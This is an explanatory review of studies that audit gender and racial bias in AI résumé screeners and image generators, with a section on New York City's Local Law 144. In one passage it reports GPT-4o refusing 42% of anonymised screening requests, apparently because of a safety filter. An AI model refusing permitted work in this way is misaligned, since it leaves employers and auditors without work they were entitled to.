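Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models, which convert texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar content have similar lists. They put 120 names on 554 real résumés, ranked the résumés by how close they were to 571 job descriptions, and checked whether each group had an equal share of the top places.

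Female names had a significant advantage in only 11.1% of the tests, and some of the remaining tests showed no significant difference between female and male names. Race mattered more than gender, with White names favored in 85.1% of tests. The gender gap also varied by race. The models tended to prefer Black women to Black men, but selected White women and White men at much more similar rates. In some comparisons, the models preferred another group to Black men in every test.

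The results also depended on details unrelated to qualifications. Shortening the résumés, which made the name a larger part of the text, increased the number of biased outcomes by 22.2%. Changing how names were matched by how common they were could change whether White or Black names were favored in most tests.

Embedding models only measure similarity, while the models behind chatbots can answer questions about an applicant. Most later studies tested these chatbot models, which have mostly favoured women. *JobFair* (Wang et al., 2024) tested ten models on male, female and neutral versions of real résumés. Seven were significantly biased against men in at least one of three industries.

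In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) asked 22 models to choose between two CVs, one with a woman's name and one with a man's, then swapped the names and asked again. If a model's choice depended only on the CVs' content, it would choose the same CV both times, and so pick one woman and one man. Across 70 professions and 30,690 valid decisions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and every model chose women significantly more often than men. If these figures are treated as selection rates, the impact ratio for men is 0.431 ÷ 0.569 ≈ 0.76, which is below four-fifths.

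Rozado found that adding an explicit "male" or "female" field to the CV increased the preference for women. The preference disappeared when Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and gave each label to women and men equally often. Most models also substantially favored whichever candidate came first in the prompt, so an auditor who always listed the man first could have mistaken this for a preference for men.

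Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used a design closer to the experiments on human employers. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level US jobs and invented candidates with identical education and work history. Each of 13 models saw one candidate at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview. Each model judged 48,048 pairs of a man and a woman.

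The oldest model, GPT-3.5, gave the same answer for both candidates in about 95% of pairs. In the rest, it advanced only the man 1,750 times and only the woman 827 times, which produces the reported gap:

(1,750 − 827) ÷ 48,048 ≈ 1.92 percentage points in favour of men

If gender made no difference, the pairs with different answers should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split. With *b* pairs in one direction and *c* in the other, the statistic is:

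χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

For GPT-3.5 this comes to about 330, whereas chance alone would rarely produce a value above 3.84. Several pairs shared each advertisement, so they were not fully independent, but Gao and colleagues found the same overall pattern when they treated all the pairs for an advertisement as one group.

GPT-3.5 was the only model that favoured men. Ten of the 12 later models favoured women, by between 0.18 and 5.80 percentage points, though the smallest gap was no longer significant after correction for the number of models tested. The other two had no detectable gap. One of them, GPT-5.4-mini, was released in March 2026, so recent models don't inevitably favour women.

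Most of this work uses English and Western résumés. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) converted 60 résumés into the standard Japanese format and tested each with 12 male and 12 female names. Five language models scored the candidates in Japanese on a scale from 1 to 10, for a management-track or professional job and a lower-status job in the same sector. Women scored 0.16 points higher on average. The models favored women as secretaries and nurses, but also as finance managers and doctors, so the preference did not simply follow traditional ideas about which jobs suit women.

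Hoffstedde and colleagues then tried two remedies. Telling the models to disregard the name and gender made no meaningful difference overall, and one model's preference for women became statistically significant only after the instruction. Removing the name eliminated nearly all of the effect. But the software replaced names with a placeholder, which led GPT-4o to refuse 42% of requests, apparently because of its own safety filter. An employer who adopted this remedy without testing it could have introduced the same problem.

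### Why the results conflict

The results may conflict because models have changed over time. Gao and colleagues suggest that older models reproduced the preferences in their training data, and that developers' later adjustments pushed models towards favouring women and then towards neutrality. This is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023 and did not compare any model before and after such an adjustment.

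Other tests of models from 2023 don't fit this explanation well. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested seven models of that generation, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. On average, the models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé. Some older models therefore already favored women, at least on the questions used in this study.

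The same model can produce different results in different tests. The table compares the findings of Gao and colleagues with those of two other studies. The JobFair result for GPT-3.5 comes from the review by Hoffstedde and colleagues, and the two studies may have used different versions of that model.

| Model | Gao and colleagues: yes or no, US entry-level jobs | Another paired test |
|---|---|---|
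| GPT-3.5 | Favoured men | Biased against men in all three industries (*JobFair*) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No detectable gap | Favoured women (Hoffstedde and colleagues) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Favoured women | No significant gap (Hoffstedde and colleagues) |

The differences must come at least partly from the tests. One important way the tests differ is in what the auditor asks. Gerszberg and colleagues asked separately whether to hire the candidate, how qualified the candidate was and how much to pay. The models generally rated women as more qualified and were more likely to recommend hiring them, but most offered them less money. Averaged over all industries, the pay gap was under three cents on the dollar. Whether an auditor reported a bias for or against women would therefore have depended on whether they asked only about hiring or only about pay.

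Audit results also depend on whether models rate CVs separately or choose between them. When Rozado's models rated each CV separately, women scored slightly higher, but the difference was negligible. The preference was much clearer in head-to-head choices. These results are compatible because, when two CVs are otherwise equal, a tiny preference hardly moves the average score but can decide every direct comparison. Employers usually have to choose between applicants, so a test that uses only ratings may understate the bias that would occur in practice.

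The other text in a prompt can also change how a model assesses a résumé. Gao and colleagues supplied only the employer, job title, location and date from each advertisement, so the models had little information about the job. Hoffstedde and colleagues review a study by Sivakaminathan and Musi in which ChatGPT reproduced the gendered language of job descriptions when it assessed candidates. They also cite evidence that a minor change to a prompt can reverse the direction of a bias. A result from one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will behave with another employer's prompt.

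A comparison of women with men can also miss an effect that both share. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes a test that included résumés without names. Adding either a man's or a woman's name lowered one model's rating of an underqualified candidate and raised another model's rating of a well-qualified candidate. In both cases, the difference between women's and men's scores could still be close to zero.

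Paired tests can still be useful despite these conflicts, because each result can be correct for the model, question and prompt that the auditor used. But an auditor can't assume that hiring software favours men because Amazon's did, or that it favours women because most recent models do. The direction of the bias has to be measured again whenever the employer changes the model or how they use it.

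A paired test that changes only the names on résumés can miss bias caused by other words. If an auditor had run such a test on Amazon's system, both versions of a résumé would still have contained "executed" or "women's chess club captain", so the test would have missed the bias those words caused. Comparing selection rates among real applicants could have revealed a gap between men and women, but not whether the words or a difference in qualifications caused it. An auditor who wants to find bias from both names and other words needs both designs.

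Nearly all these studies also tested general-purpose models with prompts the researchers wrote. A commercial screening product may add its own instructions, remove names or combine the model's answer with other scores. Outsiders seldom have access to such products, which is one reason a law requiring employers to commission audits could be valuable.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. An employer that uses a covered tool must notify applicants that it uses the tool, have an independent auditor test the tool every year, and post a summary of the results on its website.

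The law relies on selection rates and does not require paired tests. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. For a tool that scores people instead of selecting them, the city's rules replace the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the sample's median.

The required calculation, which is based on the median score, can miss disparities in who gets selected. Suppose 500 women and 500 men apply, and half of each group scores above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 50 people with the highest scores, and 40 of them are men, the selection rates are 2% for women and 8% for men, which gives a ratio of 0.25.

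The auditor normally uses data on real applicants. An employer may rely on data pooled from several companies that use the same product if it contributes its own data. Pooling helps with small samples, but it mixes applicants for different jobs at different companies, which can distort the ratio, as in the earlier example of two jobs. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules also let auditors leave out some historical data, such as certain periods, if they disclose the omission. Under the rules, auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm and how to interpret the evidence.

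An employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.5 has complied with the law, although it may face a claim under other anti-discrimination laws. Publicity was expected to reduce bias by letting applicants avoid biased tools and making employers want better ones.

Wright and colleagues studied how the law worked in practice a few months after enforcement began. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked employers for corrections. In total, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice.

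The 95% of employers did not necessarily break the law, because some may not have used hiring software and others may have used it in ways that fall outside it. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies can therefore use identical software and have different obligations, and each company judges for itself whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that replied to a survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York.

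Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an employer has posted nothing and an outsider can't tell whether it has broken the law or has nothing to report. Their sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell students, so it may not represent employers of, say, warehouse or restaurant workers.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths test. But employers with bad results have a reason not to publish them, because a low ratio could help someone sue. The fine for a single continuing violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost much more. In a companion study by Groves and colleagues, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Some people in the industry thought that many, perhaps most, of the tools on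 the market would fail the four-fifths test.

Wright and colleagues found that one employer had taken down its report before their study began. An archived copy showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. One case is not enough to establish how common such removals are, but together with the auditors' accounts it makes the published ratios a poor guide to hiring tools in general. The published ratios are also incomplete, because auditors may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The reports omitted 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly for Indigenous groups.

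The New York State Comptroller examined how the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced New York City's AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had mostly waited for complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached it. The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

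The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools. In November 2026, the law firm WilmerHale told clients in *Don't Try This in New York City* to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department under its new commissioner, Sam Levine. That advice covers the department's work generally, so it is too early to say how much attention Local Law 144 will get. New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees, which could supply some of the evidence that the published audits lack.

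The federal retreat from the four-fifths rule may give employers less to fear from publishing a low ratio, but also less reason to improve it. Private lawsuits remain a risk. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening tools discriminated against women, Black applicants and older workers. The case could make Workday responsible for its software's results, whereas Local Law 144 places its duties on employers.

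## How audits of image generators are run

There are no official rules for auditing image generators, so researchers design their own audits. They pick roles and prompt wordings, fix the generator's version and settings, and produce many images per prompt. They then discard the unusable images, label the people in the rest, and compare the shares of women and men. The conclusions they can draw from this comparison depend mainly on whether the prompt mentions gender.

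### Three kinds of prompt

If a user asks for "a woman surgeon" and gets a man, the generator has made a mistake. An auditor can count these mistakes separately for women and men, as Buolamwini and Gebru did for gender classifiers in Gender Shades. Suppose a generator draws a man for 8 of 100 requests for a woman surgeon, and a woman for 1 of 100 requests for a man surgeon. Its error rates are 8% for women and 1% for men, and both should be zero. The correct answer here comes from the user's request, whereas in Gender Shades it came from annotators.

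An auditor can also prompt for "a woman surgeon" and "a man surgeon" and compare everything in the pictures except gender. This is the same method as the paired résumé test, and using the same starting noise for both prompts makes the pictures more alike. Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) call the resulting differences "gender-to-context" bias in their survey *Gender Bias Evaluation in Text-to-image Generation*. In the studies they review, Stable Diffusion and two smaller models tended to put women in skirts and men in suits, and objects and backgrounds also differed.

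Sexualisation is harder to measure. One study in the survey generated images from the captions of real photos of women and of men, then counted how many images in each group were flagged by Stable Diffusion's safety filter. This is easy to do, but the filter may be more likely to flag a woman than a man in similar clothes.

A paired test is less conclusive for pictures than for résumés. A résumé test has one outcome, which should be the same for equally qualified candidates, but two pictures can differ in hundreds of ways. If an auditor checks 200 kinds of object at the usual 5% significance level, about ten will seem to differ between pictures of women and men by chance alone. Someone also has to decide which real differences matter. Showing male surgeons operating and female surgeons smiling at the camera seems worse than showing them in different shoes.

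When the prompt is neutral, such as "a surgeon", the auditor can measure only the share of images that show women. There are no applicants from which to calculate a selection rate, as in a hiring audit, and no labelled photos from which to calculate an error rate, as in a face recognition audit. The auditor therefore has to compare the share with an outside reference, such as equal shares of men and women or workforce figures.

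Mixing up these tests gives meaningless results. Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) avoided this in *BAFIS*, an audit of five models in English and German. Some of their German prompts used the feminine form of a job title, such as "Buchhalterin" for a female accountant. They excluded those prompts when scoring the models against an even gender split, because a model that always drew a woman for them would have been right.

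### Choosing the roles

Most audits use prompts for images of people in particular jobs. *Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023), an influential early example, tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL-E 2 on 146 occupations. The prompts took the form "Photo portrait of a laboratory technician", and each system produced 210 images for that job.

To avoid assigning a gender to people who do not exist, Luccioni and colleagues generated another 2,040 images from 68 prompts that varied gender and ethnicity, and had software sort these into 24 groups of similar-looking pictures. Then they checked which groups the job pictures most resembled. The largest group, made up mainly of pictures from prompts for White men or for people of no stated gender, accounted for 40.1% of the job pictures. Four large groups in which "woman" was a leading prompt word together accounted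 for 25.5%. Comparing the job pictures with pictures from prompts that state a gender avoids the need for a correct answer about each person's gender. But the generator's pictures of women may themselves be stereotyped.

Luccioni and colleagues also used software to caption the pictures. Among captions with a gendered word, the share that mentioned women was 38.0% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 33.5% for Stable Diffusion 2 and 20.0% for DALL-E 2.

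Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, wrote 3,217 prompts covering 1,405 everyday activities, 737 places, 500 objects and 575 occupations. They ran each prompt 200 times on five open models from the Flux and Stable Diffusion families. Occupations were an extreme case, and for most of them nearly all the pictures showed men. For objects, as in "a person and a pillow", the share of women clustered around 40%, and few objects produced only one gender. Activities were more evenly spread than occupations, while places leaned heavily towards men.

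Some of the average shares of women across the five models were:

| Prompts about | Mostly women | Mostly men |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | Baby care 88%, crafting 85%, shopping 83% | Car maintenance 8%, computer gaming 9%, watching films 10% |
| Places | Schools 68%, childcare 60% | Car-related places 7%, shipping 10% |
| Objects | Underwear and swimwear 83%, jewellery 77% | Metal objects 21%, vehicles 26% |
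| Occupations | Nursing 96%, veterinary work 90% | Construction 1%, installation 0% |

An audit of the same five models could therefore report a severe or mild skew depending on whether its prompts mentioned carpenters or pillows. The wider range of prompts also reveals patterns that a list of job titles would miss. Women appeared in 68% of laundry pictures and 66% of dishwashing pictures, but in only 24% of pictures about making or worrying about money.

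At this scale, some prompts meant to be neutral will not be. Girrbach and colleagues found that one group of activities was 98% male and noticed that its prompts contained the word "son".

### How wording changes the result

After choosing a role, an auditor has to word the prompt. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) found that "a surgeon" often produced a group of people, so they used "a portrait of a surgeon" instead. They also added a phrase about realistic photography, because 5 of 100 trial images made without it were not photorealistic.

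Vandewiele and colleagues then tested how much a single adjective in the prompt matters. They asked six open models for portraits of people in five hospital jobs, either plain or described as "aesthetic", "beautiful", "corporate" or "neutral". They generated 100 images for each combination and labelled all 15,000 by hand. The table gives the percentage of men for the plain portrait, with the lowest and highest percentages across all five wordings in brackets.

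| Model | Surgeon | Cardiologist | Hospital director | Paramedic | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 17 (5–67) | 90 (43–96) | 20 (2–41) | 4 (0–37) | 0 |
| HiDream-I1-dev | 100 (100) | 99 (73–100) | 72 (15–72) | 100 (66–100) | 0 |
| HunyuanImage 2.1 | 100 (100) | 100 (74–100) | 97 (72–97) | 100 (99–100) | 0 |
| Qwen-Image | 100 (100) | 100 (99–100) | 100 (100) | 100 (67–100) | 0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 98 (75–99) | 99 (65–99) | 99 (50–99) | 79 (21–94) | 0 |
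| Stable Diffusion XL | 100 (90–100) | 97 (79–98) | 84 (74–97) | 82 (20–82) | 0 |

All 3,000 pictures of nurses showed women. FLUX.1-dev also generated mostly women as surgeons, but men appeared in 67% of its pictures of a "corporate" surgeon and 5% of those of a "beautiful" surgeon. An auditor who had tried only one of those adjectives could have reported a bias toward men or toward women, depending on the adjective.

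Vandewiele and colleagues conclude that the word "corporate" tends to produce images of men and "beautiful" images of women. Their figures support the claim about "beautiful" better than the one about "corporate", which lowered the share of men among HiDream's hospital directors from 72% to 25% and among Stable Diffusion XL's surgeons from 100% to 94%. A word may not have the same effect on another model or another job.

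Girrbach and colleagues found much less sensitivity to wording. They replaced "a person" with "an individual", "someone", "a friend" or "a colleague" and saw only small average differences, with "an individual" producing slightly more men. The two findings are compatible because swapping near-synonyms changes a prompt less than adding "beautiful" does, and an average over thousands of prompts can be close to zero even if the wording matters a good deal for some of them.

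The phrasing and language of prompts also affect the results. Klassert and colleagues asked for images of 151 occupations by title and by description, such as "a person who manages finances for others as a profession". Descriptions and requests for groups of workers generally produced a more even gender split than job titles. With job titles, Playground v2.5 produced images of about 70% men in English and over 80% in German, where the ordinary title is grammatically masculine.

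When Klassert and colleagues combined all the prompts, however, German appeared less biased for most types of job. Women made up 14% of the faces for construction and maintenance in English and 30% in German. If the German total includes the prompts with feminine job titles, which have no English counterpart in the audit, those prompts would explain at least part of the difference.

The most drastic change to a prompt is to ask for diversity outright. Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, added such an instruction to prompts for five occupations. In images from Google's Imagen 4.0, the share of women rose from 0% to 90% among software engineers and fell from 100% to 40% among nurses. The chief executives drawn by Grok-2 went from all men to all women. The size of these shifts is uncertain because each figure is based on about ten images.

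### Fixing the version and settings

An audit result applies to one version of a generator run with particular settings. These include the random seed, which determines the starting noise, and the guidance scale, which controls how closely the image follows the prompt. Anyone can check an audit of an open model by downloading the model and running it with the same seeds and settings. Vandewiele and colleagues audited only open models for this reason, and they published the settings for all six.

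Auditors have much less control when they test commercial products. Luccioni and colleagues could not rule out that DALL-E 2 was altering their prompts before generating images, and could not be sure that they were using the same model from one day to the next. Balestri tested two commercial models and could do little more than record that they were the latest public versions on 28 January 2026. Auditing only open models avoids this problem but leaves out many of the products that people use.

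Even open models do not always get the same prompts. Girrbach and colleagues added "a high-quality picture of" to the prompts for Stable Diffusion but not for Flux, because it improved the images. This was sensible, but it makes the two model families slightly harder to compare, since a single adjective was enough to change the hospital portraits.

### Discarding images

Girrbach and colleagues removed images that showed nobody, only a distant figure in a protective suit, or both a man and a woman. If a model had fewer than 100 of its 200 images left for a prompt, they dropped that prompt for that model. This left 2,293,295 of the original 3,217,000 images, a loss of about 29%. They kept nearly every occupation, but dropped 105 of the 500 objects for Flux.

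Discarding pictures that show both men and women can change an audit's result. For example, a generator might make 100 pictures of two teachers each, with two men in 45 pictures, two women in 15, and one of each in 40. An auditor who discards the mixed pictures finds that 45 of the remaining 60 show men, or 75%. An auditor who counts people finds 130 men among 200, or 65%. Both counts are valid, but two audits that count differently could report a difference of ten percentage points between identical generators.

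Vandewiele and colleagues mostly avoided the issue by asking for portraits. They had to replace only 68 of their 15,000 images.

### Sampling error

A generator gives a different picture each time, so an output share is an estimate, much like the result of an opinion poll. If the images are independent, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) ÷ n )

Here p is the output share and n is the number of images. The margin is widest when p is 50%:

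| Images per prompt | Margin at 50% | Audit that used this number |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±31 points | Raza and colleagues |
| 20 | ±22 points | |
| 100 | ±10 points | Vandewiele and colleagues, for each wording |
| 200 | ±7 points | Girrbach and colleagues, before discarding |
| 400 | ±5 points | Balestri |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many images. Comparing two generators is harder than measuring one because both estimates have sampling error. With 100 images from each generator and shares near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about ±14 percentage points.

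The formula fails when every picture shows the same gender, because it gives a margin of zero. Imagen 4.0 drew no women among ten software engineers before Raza and colleagues added their diversity instruction. A generator could draw women up to 31% of the time and still plausibly produce ten men in a row, according to an exact calculation. Some figures in that audit must come from fewer than ten images, since shares of 29% and 71% are impossible with ten but fit seven.

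Having few images per prompt is less of a problem when the auditor only wants an average over many prompts. Klassert and colleagues generated four images for each prompt. That is too few to judge how a model draws accountants, for example, but across 151 occupations it adds up to about 600 images for each type of prompt.

The formula also assumes that the images are independent, which isn't true of pictures generated from the same wording. FLUX.1-dev's share of male surgeons was 17% for the plain portrait, 7% for "aesthetic", 5% for "beautiful", 67% for "corporate" and 17% for "neutral", averaging about 23%. If we treat the 500 pictures as independent, the standard error, which is the margin before multiplying by 1.96, is about 1.9 points. But if we want to know how the model draws surgeons in general, and treat the five wordings as a sample of the many that people might use, we have only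 five observations, ranging from 5% to 67%, and the standard error is about 11 points. Generating another 10,000 pictures from the same five wordings would hardly reduce it.

An auditor who cares only about those five wordings can use the smaller figure. Readers usually want a more general result, so once each wording has a reasonable number of images, it is better to add wordings than more images.

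### Four generations of Stable Diffusion

These problems all arise in *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026), which tested whether successive versions of Stable Diffusion had become less biased. Gupta and Brown chose ten occupations historically associated with men and ten associated with women. They wrote five neutral prompts for each, such as "a photo of a surgeon" and "a headshot of a surgeon". Four model versions each made 20 images per prompt, for a total of 8,000, and software labelled the gender of the people in them.

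Men appeared in 76.4% of the images. They even appeared in 57.6% of the images for occupations associated with women. The results by version were:

| Version | Share of men | Average distance from 50% | Variation between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 28.9 points | 9.6 points |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 31.5 points | 12.0 points |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 81.0% | 32.5 points | 12.0 points |
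| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 29.1 points | 13.3 points |

The share of men rose and then fell across versions, so the models did not steadily improve. Whether the newest version is fairer than the oldest depends on the measure. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew fewer men overall than version 1.5, but its average occupation was just as far from an even gender split. It drew more women as teachers and social workers, but its pilots were 98% male, up from 80–88% in earlier versions.

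Gupta and Brown give a 95% confidence interval of 75.1% to 78.7% for the overall share of men. This cannot be right for 8,000 images. The formula gives:

1.96 × √( 0.764 × 0.236 ÷ 8,000 ) ≈ 0.9 points

The interval should therefore run from about 75.5% to 77.3%. The published interval is twice as wide, and its midpoint is 76.9% instead of 76.4%. It nearly matches the interval for the 2,000 Stable Diffusion 1.5 images alone, which may have been printed here by mistake. The error makes the result look less precise than the formula implies, but doesn't affect the conclusion that most of the pictures showed men.

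The corrected interval is probably too narrow, though. Gupta and Brown used the same 20 seeds for every occupation and model, so each seed started 400 images. Pictures that start from the same noise may share a composition, and perhaps a tendency to show a man. When m images share a seed and the correlation between them is ρ, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

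With 400 images per seed, a correlation of just 0.01 gives a design effect of about 5 and raises the margin from 0.9 to 2.1 points. Gupta and Brown do not report the correlation, so we don't know the true margin. Reusing seeds can help when comparing models, because it makes the comparison something like a paired test. But Gupta and Brown's statistical tests treated all the images as independent, so they did not use the pairing.

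Their finding that newer versions are more sensitive to wording may also partly reflect chance. They measured sensitivity by the standard deviation of the share of men across the five wordings. With 20 independent images per wording, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points for an occupation at 50% men and 9 points for one at 80%. Much of the reported variation could therefore be noise. The increase might be real, but Stable Diffusion 3 Medium also had more occupations near 50%, where there is more noise.

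The results for women's occupations raise a more serious doubt. Gupta and Brown found that 40% of Stable Diffusion XL's nurses were men, while Vandewiele and colleagues found no men in 500 pictures from the same model. Gupta and Brown also found that 42% of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's nurses were men. Girrbach and colleagues included that model in their average of 96% women for nursing jobs, and the average could be that high only if the model drew women at least about 80% of the time.

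Sampling error cannot explain gaps like these. The wordings differed, and Gupta and Brown generated pictures at 512 by 512 pixels, although both of these models work best at 1,024 by 1,024. But Stable Diffusion 1.5 was built for the smaller size, and they still counted 35% men among its nurses. There is therefore a serious possibility that the labelling software labelled many women as men. If it did, the true share of men is lower than 76.4%, and the claim that men predominate even in women's occupations could be wrong.

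Gupta and Brown also made 100 images with OpenAI's GPT-image-1, 20 for each of five occupations. They report that 68.5% showed men, which is impossible with 100 images. The results for the five occupations add up to 70%, compared with about 84% for the Stable Diffusion models on the same occupations. Gupta and Brown call the difference small based on Cramér's V, a statistic that shrinks when one sample is much smaller than the other. A 14-point gap isn't obviously small, but 20 images per occupation with a single prompt wording are too few to say much about GPT-image-1.

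### Audits of newer and commercial models

All four Stable Diffusion versions were old when Gupta and Brown published in September 2026. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (October 2026) is the audit that best covers current products. Its 27 systems include OpenAI's GPT Image 2, Google's Nano Banana 2 and Nano Banana Pro, Midjourney v8 and FLUX.2.

This audit contains both a paired test and a neutral one. Its main prompts state the person's sex along with one of eight occupations and one of 14 ethnic or national terms, as in "a Korean female lawyer". Each combination has only five images, but a comparison of women with men can pool all the combinations, which gives 560 images of each sex per system. The auditors also left the sex, the occupation or the ethnic term out of some prompts to see what each system does by default, bringing the total to 51,300 images.

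Commercial models can skew toward different genders when given neutral prompts. Balestri used prompts such as "a person" and "someone", with no occupation. Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image mostly generated women, while OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 mostly generated men. More than 96% of the people in both models' images looked white, so an audit of gender alone would have missed the one skew they shared.

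Midjourney still leans towards men when it draws occupations. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), a collection of generated images, lists 67 occupations that Midjourney drew from a neutral prompt, and the person was a woman in 11 of them. The list gives only one gender per occupation, so it cannot show whether Midjourney would draw a woman on another attempt. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) found that another generator, Ideogram, showed women in 153 of 291 pictures of occupations (52.6%).

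Three audits of DALL-E 3 produced conflicting results. *The Digital Mirror* reported women in only 3.2% of the model's pictures for occupations with a balanced workforce. Klassert and colleagues found about equal numbers of women and men across 151 occupations, and Raza and colleagues found that seven of the ten chief executives the model drew were women. The audits used different occupations and prompt wordings, which could explain some of the difference. OpenAI can also change the model, or the way it rewrites prompts, without telling anyone, so the audits may not have tested the same system.

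## Assigning gender to generated people

To calculate what share of a generator's pictures show women, auditors first have to assign a gender to the people in them. Luna and colleagues catalogued 38 ways of measuring gender bias in generated images, and 28 of them begin with this step. Only two of those 28 use human labellers. The others use software, often gender classifiers like the ones Buolamwini and Gebru found to be much less accurate on darker-skinned women.

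Gender Shades counted a mislabelled woman as an error by the classifier. If an auditor of an image generator records a picture of a woman as a picture of a man, the audit attributes the error to the generator.

### Ways of labelling a picture

Face classifiers, the kind of tool tested in Gender Shades, learn from labelled photographs of real people. They work on generated images only if the generated faces resemble those photographs and the face alone is enough to judge gender. Human viewers also use hair and clothing, which a tight crop may remove.

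Image-text models can be used to assign gender based on the whole picture. OpenAI's CLIP, which many audits use, converts pictures and captions into lists of numbers so that a picture and a fitting caption have similar lists. The auditor compares each picture with captions such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female" and labels it with the closest match. Because one caption is always closer, this method assigns a gender even to a picture of an empty room.

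The background can also affect the label. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (Dong and Wang, 2026) cites evidence that incidental features such as background colours can predict gender even after researchers remove the person from the picture. If CLIP associates workshops with men, it may label a mechanic of ambiguous gender as a man, and the auditor would blame the generator for CLIP's stereotype.

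An auditor can give a question-answering model a picture, ask "does the person look like a male or a female?", and allow "unclear" as an answer. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), which covers people in a large collection of web images, allowed "unclear" and drew most of its training examples from images on which three models agreed. Requiring agreement removes many random errors, but models with similar training can make the same mistake, and the images on which they agree are likely to be the easy ones.

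Software is usually judged against human labels, but human labellers can disagree too. In *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026), participants rated how feminine and how masculine a set of artificial faces looked. Some saw the "male" face as relatively feminine, and the "neutral" face looked male to some and female to others. The researchers therefore used each participant's own ratings instead of the intended labels.

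A majority vote hides disagreement among viewers. If six out of ten viewers see a woman in each of 100 pictures, a majority vote gives 100% women, while the average of the individual judgements gives 60%.

Some auditors avoid assigning gender labels by comparing the pictures' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each picture. They generate pictures of "a surgeon", "a woman surgeon" and "a man surgeon", then measure which gendered set the neutral pictures resemble more. If the neutral pictures have an average similarity of 0.80 to the men and 0.72 to the women, the neutral prompt leans towards men. This method can detect differences in clothing and setting that a headcount would miss. But it doesn't give the share of women, and a gap of 0.08 is hard to interpret because its seriousness is unclear and it might come from either the people or their surroundings.

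Dong and Wang think that comparing embeddings normalizes gender classification less than direct labelling does. But they doubt that auditors can avoid classification completely, because someone still has to treat closeness to the "woman" pictures as a sign of gender.

### How labelling errors change the result

If auditors know how often their software mislabels women and men, they can work out how far its count will be off:

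observed share of women = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Here *p* is the true share of women, *a* is the rate at which the software labels women correctly, and *b* is the rate at which it mislabels men as women.

IBM's 2017 classifier mislabelled 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 12.0% of darker-skinned men. Suppose an auditor had used it on pictures of darker-skinned people, exactly half of them women, and it had made errors at the same rates:

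0.5 × 0.653 + 0.5 × 0.120 ≈ 0.387

The auditor would have reported 38.7% women and concluded that the generator favoured men, although it was perfectly balanced.

Errors can also hide a bias. With the same classifier, a generator that drew only women would appear to draw 65.3% women, and one that drew only men would appear to draw 12% women. All results fall between those figures, so the most extreme generators look more moderate than they are. Equal error rates for women and men do not solve this problem. If the software mislabels 10% of each, it reports the correct share for a set that is half women, but reports 82% for a set that is 90% women.

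Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true share:

p = (observed share − b) ÷ (a − b)

For the IBM example, (0.387 − 0.120) ÷ (0.653 − 0.120) ≈ 0.50, which recovers the half that the classifier missed.

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because dividing by 0.533 also enlarges the sampling error. With 100 pictures, the margin of error grows from about ±10 to about ±18 percentage points. If a classifier is barely better than guessing, *a* and *b* are almost equal, and no correction can make its results useful.

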